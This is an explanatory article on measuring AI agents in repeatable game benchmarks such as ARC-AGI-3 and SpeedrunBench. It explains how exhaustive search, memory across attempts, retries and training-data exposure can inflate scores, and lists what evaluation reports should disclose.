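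The program maps each level as it plays. It masks the status bar, which would otherwise make every screen look new, and treats identical screens as the same state. In each state it tries actions it hasn't tried there before, starting with clicks on shapes that look like buttons. When none are left, it follows the shortest known path to a state with untried actions. This works because the games are deterministic.

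With up to 96,000 actions per game, the program solved a median of 30 levels without training. In the official competition, a bug limited it to 12 levels on the three private games, but it still came third. The second-placed entry also used a map of states. When Rudakov and colleagues limited their program to 4,000 actions per game, it solved ten levels on the private games. Random play solved six, and an agent based on the language model GPT-4.1 solved five.

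Current models play these games far better, but the result exposed a weakness in the preview's scoring. The preview ranked entrants by the number of levels they completed and used the number of actions only to break ties, so exhaustive search was an effective strategy. Rudakov and colleagues say their method would fail if the games were random or only partly observable.

The full benchmark kept the games repeatable and changed the scoring instead. If a person needs 10 actions and a search needs 1,000, the search now earns (10/1,000)², or 0.01%, for that level. Official runs of commercial models also stop at five times the number of actions a person needs, where a solution earns at most 4%.

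If a baseline like this scores about as well as an agent, the agent may still be skilled, but its score isn't enough to show it. A low baseline score is reassuring only if the baseline was strong, which the Brute was not in Freeway. The baseline should also get at least as many actions as the agent had, including the agent's training actions if the test reuses the training levels.

### Several attempts and kept notes

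Evaluations often give an agent several attempts at a task and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. The meaning of the resulting score depends on whether the task is the same on each attempt and whether the agent remembers earlier attempts.

Imagine a door with five levers, one of which opens it. The agent pulls one lever per attempt.

| Agent | Correct lever | Opens the door within five attempts | Opens it on the sixth attempt |
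|---|---|---|---|
| Always pulls the same lever | Fixed | 20% | 20% |
| Guesses at random, no notes | Fixed | 67% | 20% |
| Keeps notes | Fixed | 100% | 100% |
| Keeps notes | New for each attempt | 67% | 20% |

None of these agents understands the door better than the others. Extra attempts don't help the first agent because every attempt is identical. The third agent succeeds on every attempt from the fifth on, entirely by recall.

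In ARC-AGI-3, remembering a level from an earlier visit would greatly raise an agent's score. Suppose a person takes 20 actions to complete a level on the first visit. An agent that takes 40, half of them to learn how the level works, scores 25%. If it returns with notes and solves the level in 15 actions, it gets the maximum score. Only the actions from the first visit should therefore count.

Notes from earlier in the same first visit do not raise the same concern, because later levels build on earlier ones and a human player remembers them too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files, so they remain available when the model's working context fills up. The entry scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, and its weights were not trained on the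 test games.

Developers can also introduce recall, because they can study public games and adjust a system to them. NVIDIA (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on the public games inside an agent system with persistent memory, though the agent may well have worked out the games for itself. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on the semi-private games is stronger evidence of general ability. High scores were harder to reach in the competition, which also uses private games and limits the hardware. The winning entry scored 72.56%, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

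Adjusting a system to a few games doesn't always help on others. The foundation had researchers build support software around three public games, then tried it on the rest. With the software from a team at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. Neither game was among the three the researchers had worked with, so the software did carry over to one unseen game, although *ARC-AGI-3* presents the result as proof that gains on seen games don't carry over to unseen ones.

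Retries can raise a score even without memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues ran each game once, reran those that scored below 80 with another model or a higher setting, and kept the better result. Suppose a game yields 100 points half the time and 60 otherwise. One run averages 80, but this rule averages 90 even if the second model is no better than the first. Zeng and colleagues state their rule, so readers can allow for it.

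*SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori et al., 2026) lets agents practise the same run repeatedly in deterministic games that start from a fixed state. In one setting, the agent never sees the screen. On each of 200 turns, it edits a complete list of button presses, the software plays the list, and the agent learns whether it reached the goal and how long it took.

On a level of the platform game SuperTux, the agents began with a slow list of 9,498 frames. The number of trials they were allowed made a large difference:

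| Model | One trial per turn | Up to 200 trials per turn |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9,428 frames | 1,847 frames |
| Kimi K3 | 9,280 frames | 1,930 frames |
| GLM 5.2 | 8,887 frames | 2,228 frames |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro finished within 7% of the human world record. It also reached 1,918 frames with one trial per turn when it started without a list, so the extra trials mainly helped it abandon a bad route. The result isn't directly comparable with the record, because the human played in real time and the agent could edit every frame.

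In Pokémon Blue, some agents played from the screen, as they do in the speedrunning track of the PokéAgent Challenge, a 2025 competition. Claude Opus 5 reached the first gym badge in 160,021 frames, compared with a human record of about 40,435. Because the game is famous, a model may also have read about its routes in training. Fujinuma and colleagues therefore compared Pokémon with Tuxemon, a similar but less well-known game. The rankings of ten models on the two games had a correlation of −0.18, which the researchers consider consistent with Pokémon's presence in the training data. This evidence is weak, because a correlation that small among ten models could easily be chance, and no model had improved the Pokémon list by more than 1%.

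A more direct test would give an agent time to practise and take notes, then measure it under three conditions. Say it succeeds in 90% of trials on the same seeds with its notes, 40% on the same seeds without them, and 55% on new seeds with them. The notes add 50 points on the familiar seeds. If the new seeds are equally hard, about 15 of those points come from general knowledge of the task and the other 35 from recall of particular episodes.

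### When the real task repeats

Relying on memory isn't always a flaw. Speedrunners compete on games that start the same way every time, and memorising a route is part of the skill. A program that fills in the same form every morning, or a machine that puts the same part in the same place, can also rely on repetition. For an agent with a job like this, the score from the second time it sees an environment may be more useful than the score from the first.

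Adding noise can make a test measure something the user doesn't need. A test with sticky actions might rank a careful but slower agent above one that performs a fixed routine perfectly, even if the real equipment never delays a command. Testing an agent without its memory can be just as artificial. OpenAI objects that the original ARC-AGI-3 test ran GPT-5.6 Sol without the retained reasoning that ChatGPT customers get, and recommends tests that match real use.

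This is a good argument for describing the task accurately, but it doesn't support a broader claim. An agent that has memorised a form may fail when the website changes, and its score on the old form doesn't predict that failure. Testers should therefore vary whatever is likely to vary in use, and by about as much. They can keep everything else fixed if they report doing so.

### What a report should state

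Readers can judge a score from an interactive test only if they know how much chance it contained and what the agent had seen before. A report should state:

- **Sources of randomness:** what varies in the starting state, the environment and the agent's own choices, with exact settings such as the stickiness.
- **Distinct starts and seeds:** how many there were, as well as the number of episodes, and whether different seeds produced different games.
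- **Earlier exposure:** whether the agent trained on the test seeds or levels, and whether its developers could see them or adjust the agent to its results.
- **Attempts and memory:** how many attempts the agent had, which one counted, and what it could keep between them.
- **Spread of scores:** the distribution across seeds, with an error bar based on the number of independent starts or seeds.

A report of an evaluation score might read, "The agent played 500 levels once each, generated from 500 seeds it had not trained on, with a stickiness of 0.25. We erased its notes after every level. It averaged 612 points, with a 95% interval of 592 to 632. Replaying its recorded actions on new seeds averaged 95 points, and random play averaged 90."
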